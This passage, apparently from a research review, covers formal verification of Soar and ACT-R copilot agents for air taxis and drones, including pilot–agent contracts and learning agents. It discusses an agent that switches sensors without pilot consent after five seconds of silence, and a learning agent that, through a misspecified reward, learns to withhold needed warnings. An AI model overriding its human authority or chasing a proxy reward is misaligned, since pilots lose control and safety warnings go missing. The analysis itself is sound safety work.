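These are good results for ACT-R research, but they come from models with few possible choices. In the second experiment, each additional counting step adds 30 states, because the model simply goes on to the next number. The spatial reasoning model has only 701 states. An agent in an aircraft gets new readings at every step, and each combination of readings can lead to a different state. The number of states then multiplies with each added variable, a problem known as state explosion.

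The published translation of the copilot's takeoff rule lists 17 variables. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ combinations, and a program that checked a million per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. The agent cannot reach most of these combinations. nuXmv also represents sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state, but the formulas can grow too large as well. Restricting how the inputs can change makes the search smaller, but the proof then covers only inputs that change in those ways.

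### Comparing rules in pairs

Another method, from Gall and Frühwirth (2017), *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R*, compares a model's rules in pairs instead of searching its states. It tests whether the model is confluent, meaning that it reaches the same result from the same starting point whichever matching rule fires first. The hungry and thirsty agent would be confluent even without its priority for eating, because it ends up neither hungry nor thirsty whether it eats or drinks first.

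For each pair of rules, the test constructs a general situation in which both match. It applies each rule separately and checks whether the two results can lead to a common state. For models that always terminate, these checks are enough to decide whether the model is confluent. A model with 40 rules has 820 pairs, counting each rule paired with itself, no matter how many states it can reach.

Gall and Frühwirth translated ACT-R into Constraint Handling Rules, a logic programming language that already had a confluence test, and proved in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) that the translation matches their abstract definition of ACT-R. The existing test also covered states that ACT-R forbids, such as a buffer with two records, so they restricted it to states that can occur.

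Most cognitive models would fail the test, but their designers would not mind because the conflicts are usually deliberate. Gall notes in *Confluence Analysis of Cognitive Models with Constraint Handling Rules* that such models usually contain competing strategies on purpose. The test is useful because it lists the conflicts, so the modeller can look for unintended ones. It also flags rules that request a fact from memory, since the same request might return different facts. A model that counts avoids this problem only if its memory contains a single successor for each number.

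Confluence constrains only a model's final state, so it is too weak a requirement for a copilot. An agent that warns the pilot about the GPS before taking off may finish in the same state as one that gives the warning after taking off.

### From the model to the agent

A property that nuXmv verifies in the model may still fail in the agent. For a property about all runs, the result carries over only if the model includes everything relevant that the agent could do and the formula expresses what the engineer meant. Omitting behaviour is dangerous because the proof does not cover what is missing. If the model includes behaviour the agent cannot produce, the checker may print counterexamples that could never happen, which is inconvenient.

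#### Is the translation faithful?

When operators compete, the copilot's translator produces a model that allows too few behaviors. Neogi and colleagues describe Soar's procedure for choosing an operator as a sequence of eight tests with five points where it can stop. The translator keeps only two levels of priority. It puts operators with priority at the top of a case block and the others at the bottom, and nuXmv takes the first one whose guard holds.

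Suppose takeoff and report-sensor are both possible and neither has priority. Soar would reach a tie impasse, or choose at random if the programmer had marked them as indifferent. The model always chooses the operator that comes first in the block. If report-sensor comes first, nuXmv could prove that the agent always reports the error before taking off, while the real agent might take off first half the time. Two priority levels are enough if operators of equal priority never compete, and an engineer could use the checker to prove that first.

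The model can also behave differently from Soar when a proposal lapses. In the small model, takeoff remains the operator at a throttle of 0.9 because the last entry of the case block keeps the current operator, and the published translation of the takeoff rule ends with the same entry. Soar would withdraw the proposal and, with no other candidate, reach an impasse. The counterexample therefore shows a real gap in the rules, but through a sequence of steps that Soar would not follow. The real throttle could still pass 1.0 another way, for example if a command to increase it stayed on the output link. Engineers can check a counterexample by running it on the real agent, but they have no such simple test for a proof.

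Comparing a translation with Soar also requires an exact account of what Soar does. When a team began to reprogram Soar in 1990, their main obstacle was their own understanding of its details. The published papers and the manual were out of date, too abstract and inconsistent with the running program. *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (Milnes, Pelton and colleagues, 1992) therefore describes the whole architecture, including input and output, impasses and chunking, in a notation based on set theory. It covers the sixth version of Soar and is over 200 pages long. The algorithm for the copilot's translator has 42 lines and does not include impasses. Much of the difference is detail that a copilot without subgoals never uses, but the engineer has to know that this detail is not needed.

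A mathematical proof that the translation is correct would help. Bhattacharyya, Griessler and colleagues provide one for a translation from Soar rules to timed automata that they developed for drones. Such a proof covers the method, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. TCAVL (2025), a translator from Soar to Uppaal, received corrections in August 2025 to how it followed references and expanded conditions with several alternatives.

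People who translate by hand make mistakes too. In their paper on the Common Model of Cognition, Ganeriwala and colleagues found the work tedious and error-prone even for three toy models. They describe translation in the abstract as a way to "enable automated analysis", but they did not run the automated verification, so the paper shows only that the models can be written in nuXmv's language. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) avoid this kind of translation by checking the agent's own program, which is written in terms of beliefs and goals.

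#### Is the environment realistic?

The copilot's model includes a template of the aircraft, based on data from X-Plane. It specifies, for example, how altitude depends on throttle and how large a sensor error must be to count. Without the template, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or in which the sensor error disappeared before the agent had diagnosed it.

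If the proof is meant for healthy aircraft, the template is right to exclude the run in which the aircraft stays on the ground at full throttle, but an aircraft with a failed engine might do that. The vanishing sensor error is even harder to dismiss, because GPS reception can come and go among tall buildings. A proof that relies on the template therefore applies only to flights in which the aircraft responds normally and sensor errors last long enough to be diagnosed. To cover the other flights, an engineer has to loosen the template and deal with the counterexamples the model checker then finds.

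The Java program is also part of the agent's environment. It calculates the differences between the sensors, and the Soar rules only compare the results with a limit. The team separated these tasks because mixing calculations with the agent's decisions had made verification harder. As a result, if the Java program calculates a difference wrongly, the pilot gets the wrong warning even though the proof about the agent still holds.

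#### Is it the right property?

Even with a perfect model, a formula can be weaker than it looks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list F (X *p* → *q*) as one pattern for abnormal situations, where X means "at the next step". In their example, *p* is "the counter for switching to lidar is at most 5" and *q* is "the sensor in use is lidar". The formula requires this implication to hold at only one moment, so an agent that never switched to lidar would satisfy it if the counter ever went above 5. To require the implication at every moment, the formula would have to start with G instead of F.

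The 2018 takeoff copilot is another example. Its requirement, as worded, was that the callout follows when the airspeed is greater than 80, but the formula tested for exactly 80. If the modelled airspeed jumped from 79 to 81, the formula would be true even if the copilot never made the callout.

Some properties are correct but cover only half of the requirement. nuXmv proved that the air-taxi copilot does not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. An agent that never changed sensors would also satisfy this property. The engineer needs a second property, which requires the copilot to change sensors once the pilot has agreed and another sensor is reliable.

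Properties of this kind also do not establish that an agent behaves like an expert. In 2004, Mili, MacKlem and colleagues proposed in *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models* that designers write such requirements in separate layers. The functional layer defines what counts as doing the task correctly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, it forbids putting a disk on top of a smaller one. The cognitive layers describe what makes the performance human, such as learning not to repeat a mistake or taking about as long as a person would. Designers could verify the functional layer and test whatever they could not formalise in the cognitive layers.

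The published examples of the copilot's queries all belong to the functional layer. Some habits of a good first officer, such as waiting for the pilot to acknowledge a warning before moving on, would also be easy to write in temporal logic. Writing a formula for whether a busy pilot will understand the warning would be much harder.

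## Verifying the pilot and the agent together

An agent can meet all its requirements and still be part of an unsafe team. The autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, for example, could level the aircraft off at an altitude the crew had selected. But if a pilot adjusted the rate of climb while the aircraft was levelling off, the autopilot discarded the selected altitude and the aircraft kept climbing. Pilots expected it to level off anyway. Because the autopilot was working as designed, checking its software against the specification would not have exposed the problem.

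The air-taxi copilot could fail in a similar way. It may issue every sensor warning on time, but a warning achieves little if the pilot is too busy to respond. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore modelled the pilot as well as the agent and proved properties of the two together.

### Requirements from the airline cockpit

Many of these properties come from Crew Resource Management, the airline training that is also why the agent waits for the pilot to acknowledge a message. The training makes the human the pilot in command, who listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow the training's rules.

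These rules determine what the display must do. A crew member who notices an unreliable sensor must tell the pilot in command, so the display must show the agent's warning. The pilot in command decides whether to keep using the sensor, so the display must also accept an answer. An engineer can easily turn these rules into requirements written as formulas, such as the rule against changing sensors when the pilot disagrees.

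The formal model captures only part of the human first officer's habit. A first officer may notice from a distracted "yes" that the captain has not taken in a warning, and repeat the warning. The model includes only the answer, not how it was said, so a proof can show that the pilot acknowledged the warning but not that the pilot understood it.

### Contracts between pilot and agent

Adding a pilot and several sensors to the nuXmv model of the agent would make an already large search larger. Contracts avoid this because they describe each component only by what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

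Suppose a sensor guarantees a new position every second, provided it has power. The agent guarantees a warning within one second of receiving a bad position, provided positions arrive every second. An engineer can conclude, without looking at the agent's rules, that a warning appears within two seconds of the position going bad as long as the sensor has power.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineer must show that each component's assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees or from stated assumptions about the outside world, and that the guarantees together imply the desired property. Someone must also show separately that each real component satisfies its contract.

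Two components that depend on each other can be verified together without circular reasoning if there is a delay somewhere in the loop between them. In the air-taxi model, the pilot answers the agent's warnings, and the agent acts on those answers. The pilot's answer at each step depends on the agent's warning at the previous step, so the proof can advance one step at a time.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues modeled the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing the components of embedded systems and the connections between them. The model contains the pilot, the agent, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. The last sensor shows when the aircraft has landed, after which the pilot can no longer abort the landing.

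AADL describes the structure, and the AGREE tool (Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment) adds the contracts. AGREE translates them into Lustre, a language in which all components advance in step, and passes the result to a model checker. It can also test whether the requirements on one component conflict. For example, the agent might be required to change sensors whenever the pilot agrees, but also never to change to an unreliable sensor. If the pilot agrees when no other sensor is reliable, no program could satisfy both requirements. The published contract avoids this conflict by having the agent keep the current sensor when it has nothing to recommend.

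### When an unreliable sensor may stay in use

The agent counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to the position reported by at least one other sensor. The permitted horizontal and vertical distances depend on the aircraft's height above the ground. If GPS matches the lidar closely enough, the lidar also matches GPS, so both count as reliable. There can therefore never be exactly one reliable sensor, and three of the nine team properties that Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved follow from this.

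However, "reliable" in these properties refers to the agent's assessment, which may be wrong. If two sensors drift together, each makes the other look reliable, and all nine properties can still hold even though the agent marks the third, correct sensor as unreliable.

The most informative of the nine limits how long the team can go on using a sensor that the agent considers unreliable. For GPS, it reads

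(GPS in use now ∧ GPS unreliable now) → (pilot disagrees now ∨ GPS reliable one step ago ∨ no sensor reliable one step ago)

The arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". So if the aircraft is using an unreliable GPS, either the pilot has rejected the warning, GPS has only just failed, or there was nothing better to change to. In the run below, the lidar is reliable throughout and the last two rows show alternative third steps:

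| Step | GPS | Pilot's answer | Sensor in use | Why the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | none | GPS | GPS is reliable |
| 2 | unreliable | none | GPS | GPS has only just failed |
| 3, if the pilot disagrees | unreliable | disagree | GPS | The pilot rejected the warning |
| 3, if the pilot agrees | unreliable | agree | lidar | GPS is no longer in use |

To prove the property, suppose that GPS is in use and unreliable, that it was already unreliable one step ago, and that another sensor was reliable then. The pilot must now have disagreed. The pilot's contract guarantees an answer one step after a warning, so the pilot has either agreed or disagreed. Suppose the pilot agreed. If GPS was also in use one step ago, the agent had recommended a reliable sensor and would have changed to it, so GPS would not be in use now. If a different sensor was in use one step ago, the agent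 must have just changed to GPS on its own recommendation, which is impossible because it recommends only reliable sensors and GPS was unreliable. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the pilot disagreed.

The argument relies on the pilot answering, on the agent changing sensors when the pilot agrees, and on the agent recommending only reliable sensors. If any of these fails, the aircraft may keep flying on a bad sensor.

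### Errors between the contracts and the agent

Three of the nine findings in the 2021 project concern the contracts. In Finding 7, misplaced parentheses in the agent's requirements affected which sensor it recommended. To take an invented example, an engineer might write "recommend a change if GPS is unreliable and the lidar is reliable or the inertial unit is reliable". In most formal languages "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the agent would recommend a change whenever the inertial unit was reliable, even if GPS was reliable too.

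Finding 8 was a mistake in the expectations of the pilot. After an aborted landing, the modelled pilot chose a new landing place one step after the options were ready, which was too late. The correction presumably makes the pilot choose in the same step. A real pilot has to read the options first, so whether choosing in the same step is realistic depends on how much time a step represents.

Finding 9 was a fault in the agent itself. The contract requires the agent to check that the replacement sensor is reliable before it recommends a change. The Soar agent did not check, so it could advise the pilot to switch from one unreliable sensor to another. A pilot who trusted the advice would agree, and the proof above would no longer apply, because it relies on this check.

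Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed the missing check while matching the contracts to properties that nuXmv could verify. The match was imperfect, partly because they had designed the Soar agent in parallel with the architecture model. For instance, the contracts refer to a recommended sensor, which the agent does not represent. The two tools also use different logics. AGREE's contracts can easily refer to a variable's value at the previous step, but in nuXmv an engineer may have to add a variable to store it.

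Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore checked the closest equivalent of each requirement. For the contract about changing sensors, they checked the property that a sensor must be faulty and the pilot must agree before any change. That property does not cover the replacement's condition, so an agent with the fault in finding 9 passes. The proof about the pilot and agent as a team relies on the agent keeping its full contract, but the proof about the agent establishes something weaker, so together they do not show that the real team has the nine properties. The researchers recommend building future agents from the interface and requirements in the architecture model, and updating both together.

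### A pilot who does not answer

The 2021 study assumed that the pilot answers every warning and left late or missing answers to future work. The later analysis used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets an engineer make a component break its contract and see which team properties fail. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis lists a delayed answer from the pilot as one of the faults the project examined this way.

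In 2025, Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled a pilot who gives no answer while a warning is active. Two requirements failed. One said that the pilot answers warnings, so it failed by definition. The other was the property that limits the use of an unreliable sensor, and the tool produced a counterexample with only two steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's assessment of sensor 1 | unreliable | unreliable |
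| Size of the error | level 1 | level 2 |
| Pilot's answer | none | none |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | yes, by convention | yes |

At step 0, the pilot has not yet had a chance to answer. By step 1, the agent has recommended sensor 2, but it may not switch sensors without the pilot's agreement. The agent has satisfied its contract throughout, yet sensor 1 stays in use even though the pilot has not disagreed, that sensor did not fail just then, and a reliable alternative was available.

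The tool's own output is a longer table of variable names and values, which an engineer has to interpret. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) lists cryptic results among the reasons systems engineers do not use formal methods more widely, along with a lack of commercial tools and poor integration with their existing tools.

### Who decides after five seconds

In the 2025 design, the agent can change sensors by itself if it gets no answer for five seconds. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 260 metres in that time, which is a long way among tall buildings.

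The agent may do this only if the error is "within a safety threshold". Ganeriwala and colleagues use almost the same phrase for errors so large that the agent always warns the pilot, so the limit probably restricts automatic changes to safety-critical errors. But then the change would not prevent their counterexample, because its errors are at the two intermediate levels, where the agent would still wait indefinitely for a silent pilot to respond.

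Even for safety-critical errors, the original property would fail during the five-second wait, unless a single step lasted that long. The property needs a further exception for the time the pilot still has to answer, and the model needs a clock to measure that time. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested automatic changes in flight simulations without pilot input, but do not report a proof for an architecture that includes these changes.

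The pilot is described as retaining ultimate authority over final decisions. In the 2021 design, the agent could not change sensors until the pilot agreed. The newer agent acts unless the pilot vetoes the action within five seconds, so the property that nuXmv proved for the earlier agent would be false for it.

A pilot who looks up after six seconds finds that the agent has already changed the sensor. To keep the final say, the pilot needs a way to change it back, and the agent must then leave it alone. Otherwise the warning would remain active, the five-second wait could restart, and the agent could then overrule the pilot. An engineer could write both conditions as contracts, but the nine properties from 2021 don't include them.

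There is still a good case for letting the agent act when the pilot does not respond. The pilot may be ill or dealing with something more urgent, and many airlines teach first officers to take control if the captain fails to respond to two challenges. But a pilot flying by sight may also ignore a GPS warning on purpose, and the agent cannot tell why the pilot is silent. Changing a position sensor is easy to reverse, but the same rule would be much harder to defend for a decision such as aborting a landing.

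### What a requirement on a person can mean

The pilot's contract records what Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect a pilot to do. They put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because one "cannot place requirements on a human" as one can on software. They suggest testing these expectations with people in a simulator and building some into the display. For example, the display could grey out the option to abort a landing except during the landing phase.

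A display can prevent an action in this way, but it cannot make a pilot respond to a warning. The sensor property depends on the pilot responding, so verifying the property requires evidence about how people behave.

Under the pilot's contract, the pilot gives an answer about a sensor if, and only if, the agent marked that sensor as unreliable one step earlier. Taken literally, this means the pilot has to answer again at every step while the warning lasts. No pilot would do this, but a display could satisfy the contract by storing the last answer and repeating it. The engineer would then have to decide how long a stored answer remains valid, since a pilot who rejected a warning about a small error might accept one about a large error a minute later.

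A contract of this kind is either true or false, so it can't express degrees of pilot reliability. Suppose a pilot answers 95% of warnings in time, each independently of the others. Over 20 warnings, the pilot has a 64% chance of missing at least one. The 2021 proof doesn't cover a flight on which that happens. The fault analysis shows that a missed answer can be dangerous, but doesn't estimate how often one will occur.

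### Putting a cognitive model in the pilot's place

An engineer can replace the fixed expectation with a model of how the pilot behaves. *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling* distinguishes task models from cognitive models in formal verification. A task model lists the steps a person should carry out, and sometimes the errors people make in doing so. A cognitive model represents the perception, memory and decisions behind those steps, so it can predict when a person will be late or forget something.

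A simple model of the pilot might have three states, in which the pilot has not noticed the warning, has noticed but not answered it, or has answered it. Suppose the pilot has a 50% chance of noticing in each second and then needs one more second to answer. To answer within five seconds, the pilot must notice within four, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If a heavy workload reduces the chance of noticing to 20% per second, the probability of answering in time falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The team can then set a numerical requirement, such as a maximum probability that the aircraft flies for more than five seconds on an unreliable sensor.

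This is a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Engineers could estimate its probabilities directly from recordings of people, but *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control* warns that limited or unreliable data can produce a model that fits the recordings but fails elsewhere. The paper proposes building an ACT-R model of the person and deriving the Markov model from it. Its example is a person who chooses between two ways of controlling a swarm of robots.

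It is difficult to keep enough of a person's behaviour in a model that can still be verified. In *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, Feng considers cognitive architectures too complex to verify and simple state machines not detailed enough to capture an operator's characteristics. For example, the hand translation by Ganeriwala and colleagues omits the random element in memory retrieval, one of the things that could make a modelled pilot answer late. They plan to add response times and learning later. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which applies cognitive models to drivers, describes attempts to connect formal methods and cognitive modelling as still at an early stage.

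The US military's research agency, DARPA, is funding such work for mixed-reality headsets, which combine computer images with the wearer's view. DARPA's *ICS* describes a 36-month programme, Intrinsic Cognitive Security, that aims to prove that a headset's design limits attacks on the wearer's mind. An attacker might flood the display with information to cause motion sickness, or use real objects to set off false alarms. The first phase develops the guarantees and the cognitive models needed to prove them, and the second tests their usefulness on prototypes. *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (2025) says the programme treats such attacks as a risk and seeks probabilistic guarantees of human performance, which is more realistic than a contract under which the user always notices.

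One of the programme's projects, MATRICS, is led by Collins Aerospace, with the Florida Institute of Technology as a partner. It is separate from the NASA-funded work on the air-taxi copilot but involves some of the same researchers. Iowa State University's *MATRICS* lists a paper that Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues presented at SysCon, the IEEE systems conference, in 2026, *Compositional Reasoning over System Architectures with Integrated Cognitive Models*. The title describes a cognitive model inside an architecture of contracts, a combination that the 2021 study lacked. Soar's list of publications for 2026 includes the project's translation from Soar to PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. An engineer could use such a tool to calculate probabilities like the 94% above for much larger models.

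The result of the three-state model still depends entirely on the chance that the pilot notices a warning. Engineers would have to measure that chance at the workloads a pilot might face, and an attacker who floods the display with false alarms can push it below anything they measured. David-John, a researcher on a project that models mixed-reality users, calls a formal understanding of human behaviour "extremely difficult" (Virginia Tech, 2025).

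## Verifying an agent that learns

The proofs about the pilot and the copilot hold only while the copilot satisfies its contract, which it may stop doing as it learns. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) warns that a learning system's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data. A proof does not rely on a sample in this way, but it covers only the version of the agent that was verified, so it may not hold for the agent in use if learning has changed it.

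How much of the proof still holds depends on what learning can change. If learning ends before verification, engineers check the same agent that runs in the aircraft. If learning continues but adjusts only numeric preferences, the rules stay the same but the chance of selecting each operator changes. If the agent can add rules, it may behave in ways that the model checker did not cover.

### Learning that ends before the check

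An engineer can train a Soar agent, switch its learning off and then translate what it has learned. Chunks, the rules that Soar builds from reasoning in a subgoal, have the same form as handwritten rules, so a translator can treat both alike. Numeric preferences are harder to translate because nuXmv does not calculate probabilities. The simplest solution is to make the trained agent always choose the operator with the highest score.

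The air-taxi copilot learns whether to warn about each of three sensors at each of two levels of error, so its training determines six yes-or-no answers. These allow only 2⁶ = 64 possible agents, and an engineer could verify all of them before training begins.

Even after the updates stop, the agent could respond differently to the same error on two flights if it still picks responses at random, weighted by their scores. It also matters when the training stops. Ellis and colleagues point out that the simpler forms of reinforcement learning, which keep a table of values, require the agent to visit each situation many times. If a large lidar error has come up only twice, the scores for responding to it will still be near their starting values, and the proof, though correct, would be about a half-trained agent.

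### A drone that adds a rule

The cargo drone that loses its radio link is an example of an agent that adds rules. Over lightly populated ground, its plan allowed both a one-minute and an eight-minute wait, and the agent learned to prefer shorter waits. With clearer names, the chunk it learned reads:

```
sp {prefer*shorter*timer
   (state <state> ^operator <short> +
                  ^operator <long> +)
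   (<short> ^timerLength 2)
   (<long> ^timerLength 4)
   -->
   (<state> ^operator <short> > <long>)}
```

Suppose an engineer had proved that the drone is safe whichever timer it picks. The chunk only removes one of the choices, so the proof would normally still hold. But if a designer had marked the four-minute timer as best for part of the route, the chunk would overrule that mark, and the drone would do something new. If another rule preferred the longer timer, the two rules would cause a conflict impasse.

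Chunks that propose or apply operators can change more. If the checked model included the subgoal that produced them, these chunks would mostly make behaviour the model already allowed happen sooner. If the translator left subgoals out, as the copilot's translator does, the chunks could add behaviour that the model lacked.

In *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, Neogi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) translate the drone's rules into timed automata, using a method that does not depend on how the agent acquired a rule. The companion paper on airline strategies lists six requirements that they verified in Uppaal. Five concern the contingency plan, such as starting a timer when the drone loses its link. The sixth requires learned rules to resolve ties between operators. On a laptop, Uppaal took an average of 1.21 seconds to verify that a tie occurs and 20.85 seconds to verify that the agent resolves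 ties by selecting the best learned solution.

Neogi and colleagues regard these times as evidence that the approach scales. They ran each check 100 times, which shows that the times are steady, but they would have to vary the number of rules or drones to find out how the times grow.

A more serious gap is that none of the six requirements directly states the limit on what the agent may learn. Under that limit, the drone must not fly over a populated area for more than one minute without a link. The closest requirement is that the drone turn back in an emergency, such as when a one-minute timer has run out over a populated area. Suppose the agent instead starts a two-minute timer and the drone reaches a town 30 seconds later. Unless another rule prevents this, the drone will fly over the town for 90 seconds before it turns back. Proving that the agent uses the best solution it has learned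 does not prove that this solution is safe.

Two of the other requirements call for different contingencies over the same lightly populated area. Both requirements can hold if the agent starts one contingency after the other, or if the queries test only whether each can happen. In either case, the requirements do not specify which timer should come first.

The paper also prints the same chunk twice, once as the preference for shorter timers and once as the rule for the new four-minute timer. Readers therefore cannot inspect the rule that created the timer, even though creating an option is a bigger change than ranking two existing ones.

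Neogi and colleagues describe a breadth-first search that is meant to include behaviour the agent might still learn. The model must therefore represent how Soar builds chunks as well as the chunks it has already built. They also suggest that agents share records of the conditions in which they turned their drones around. One drone could then behave differently because of what happened to another, so engineers would have to recheck every drone that received the records.

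### Learning when to warn

The copilot's designers gave learning a smaller role. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 study by Narayan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, presented a framework for this. In 2025, Ganeriwala and colleagues extended it to several sensors and gave the agent more freedom to act alone. For each sensor, the agent learns only about the two intermediate levels of error, and fixed rules cover the other levels.

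The contracts in the 2025 study follow the same division. They require the agent to judge a sensor reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety-critical range. Between those ranges, a warning should become more likely after the pilot accepts one and less likely after the pilot rejects one. But the model includes neither a definition of "likely" nor the learning.

This omission can be an advantage. If the model lets the agent either warn or stay silent at the intermediate levels, a property proved for the model holds for all 64 sets of preferences, even if the preferences change mid-flight. However, such a proof cannot show that the agent learns what the pilot wants, which requires an experiment.

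In the training trials, the team introduced random sensor errors and let the agent decide whether to warn. A scripted pilot supplied the rewards of +1 and −1. In the tests, the error rose step by step until it reached the safety threshold. The script called for a warning whenever the error value was 9 or more, which is where level 2 begins. The paper also has a table of the pilot's preferences, and it does not match the script:

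| Sensor | Error | Preference in the table | Preference in the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | level 1 | warn | stay silent |
| GPS | level 2 | stay silent | warn |
| Lidar | level 1 | warn | stay silent |
| Lidar | level 2 | warn | warn |
| Inertial unit | level 1 | stay silent | stay silent |
| Inertial unit | level 2 | stay silent | warn |

The two agree in only two of the six cases. The GPS preferences in the table are also odd, because this pilot would want to hear about a small error but not a larger one.

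The learned scores do not resolve the mismatch. The agent's score for warning about a low lidar error was −1.00, which fits the script but not the table. Its score for a low inertial error was 0.95, which fits neither if "low" means level 1. Ganeriwala and colleagues may have trained the agent more than once with different scripts. They conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but a reader cannot confirm this without knowing which preferences the script used. They also do not report the number of trials or the rate of wrong decisions.

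A scripted pilot also makes learning easier because the script can penalise the agent for staying silent when it should have warned. A real pilot who gets no warning may not know that one was needed. In the design for real use, the agent learns from whether the pilot accepts or rejects an alert, so it gets no feedback when it stays silent. Once the agent has learned not to warn about some error, the pilot will rarely have a chance to correct the agent.

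A real pilot may also reject a correct warning because it comes at a bad moment. The agent would treat the rejection as evidence against warning. Ellis and colleagues describe the general problem, in which an agent maximises a reward that differs from what the designer intended and does not achieve the real goal. Here, the reward measures whether the pilot welcomed the warning, which may differ from whether the pilot needed it.

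### From scores to missed warnings

Suppose the agent uses the Boltzmann policy and, at level 2, scores "warn" at 0.9 and "do not warn" at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance of a warning is about 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, it is about 0.9997, so the agent misses roughly one warning in 3,000. The chance of at least one missed warning is about 3.3% over 100 independent cases and about 28% over 1,000.

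Lowering the temperature further, to 0.04, would make the agent miss only about one warning in 500 million. But the temperature determines only how closely the agent follows its scores. If the two scores were swapped, the agent would almost certainly stay silent at the same setting.

The scores can also change quickly. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the agent counts only the immediate reward, so that each rejected warning moves the score for warning a fifth of the way towards −1. If the score for silence stays at 0.1 and the temperature at 0.1, a few rejections in a row have this effect:

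| Rejections | Score for warning | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 76% |
| 3 | −0.03 | 22% |

Three rejections are enough to turn an agent that almost always warns into one that usually stays silent. A probability that an engineer calculated from the original scores would be out of date after the first rejection.

### Proving a probability

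An ordinary model checker treats a one-in-3,000 event like any other event that can happen. If the requirement is that the agent warns of every level 2 error, nuXmv will print a counterexample at any temperature above zero. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a violation is. PRISM, a widely used tool for this, takes a model in which each step can have several outcomes with stated probabilities. For the copilot at a temperature of 0.1, a model of 100 errors could be:

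```
dtmc
const double p = 0.99966;
module alerts
  errors : [0..100] init 0;
  missed : bool init false;
  [] errors<100 -> p   : (errors'=errors+1)
                 + 1-p : (errors'=errors+1)&(missed'=true);
  [] errors=100 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain, the kind of model used earlier for a pilot who may not notice a warning. Each error raises the count by one, and with probability 1 − *p* it also records a missed warning. The query

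P=? [ F missed ]

asks for the probability that the agent ever misses a warning, and the answer is the same 3.3%. A formula was enough here, but PRISM can do the same for models in which the errors, the agent's rules and the pilot's answers all affect one another.

A probabilistic requirement that an agent warn of an error should include a deadline. Suppose an error persists, and the agent decides afresh every second whether to warn, at a temperature of 1. It stays silent about 31% of the time, so the chance that it has still not warned after ten seconds is about one in 120,000. If the error lasts forever, the agent eventually warns with probability 1, even though a run exists in which it never does. When checking the property that the agent eventually warns, nuXmv would report that run as a counterexample, while PRISM would accept the property. If a pilot needs the warning within five seconds,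 neither result shows whether it will arrive in time.

Some probabilities in the model are unknown, such as how often a particular pilot will reject a warning. PRISM's Markov decision processes can leave these choices open, and the tool then finds the highest or lowest probability of an outcome over all the ways of making them. The copilot would be least likely to give a warning if the pilot rejected every one. An engineer who knows only a range for a probability, such as 5% to 20%, can use PRISM's models that accept intervals.

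*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a program that translates an agent into this form. The program creates one variable for each of the agent's beliefs and one for each plan. The model runs the reasoning cycle in two steps, updating the beliefs first and then the state of each plan. Translation takes tens of milliseconds. One sample query is for the maximum probability that the agent will at some point execute "go left" and "go right" at the same time.

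*Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models* (Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to Soar models that involve chance by translating them into PRISM. A Soar translator has to handle operators and preferences instead of plans, and it must apply Soar's other preferences before the numeric ones. Otherwise, PRISM could assign a probability to an operator that another rule had prohibited.

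Including the learning itself in the model is harder. PRISM's ordinary variables are true-or-false values or whole numbers, usually within a fixed range, so an engineer would have to round the scores. Scores run from −1 to 1, so rounding to the nearest 0.01 gives each one 201 possible values. One sensor at one level of error has two scores and 40,401 combinations, which is manageable. The copilot's 12 scores together have about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations. The engineer could instead check each pairing of sensor and error level separately, if what the agent learns about one pairing does not affect the others.

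### Freezing, bounding and checking again

Freezing the agent after training gives the clearest guarantee, but it stops the agent from adapting. Ganeriwala and colleagues hope to adapt the copilot to different pilots, whereas a frozen version would suit only the pilot, or the script, that trained it. An airline could freeze a separate version for each pilot and check them all in advance, since there are only 64 possibilities. It would still need a way to load the right one, and a pilot's preferences may change.

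Bounding lets the agent keep learning but limits what the learning can affect. The copilot's fixed ranges are one example, and an engineer could also limit the scores. If a rule kept the score for warning at least 0.8 above the score for silence, the chance of a warning at a temperature of 0.1 would stay at or above 0.9997, however often the pilot rejected warnings. The agent would then have little left to learn, so this makes sense only for errors the pilot should nearly always be warned about.

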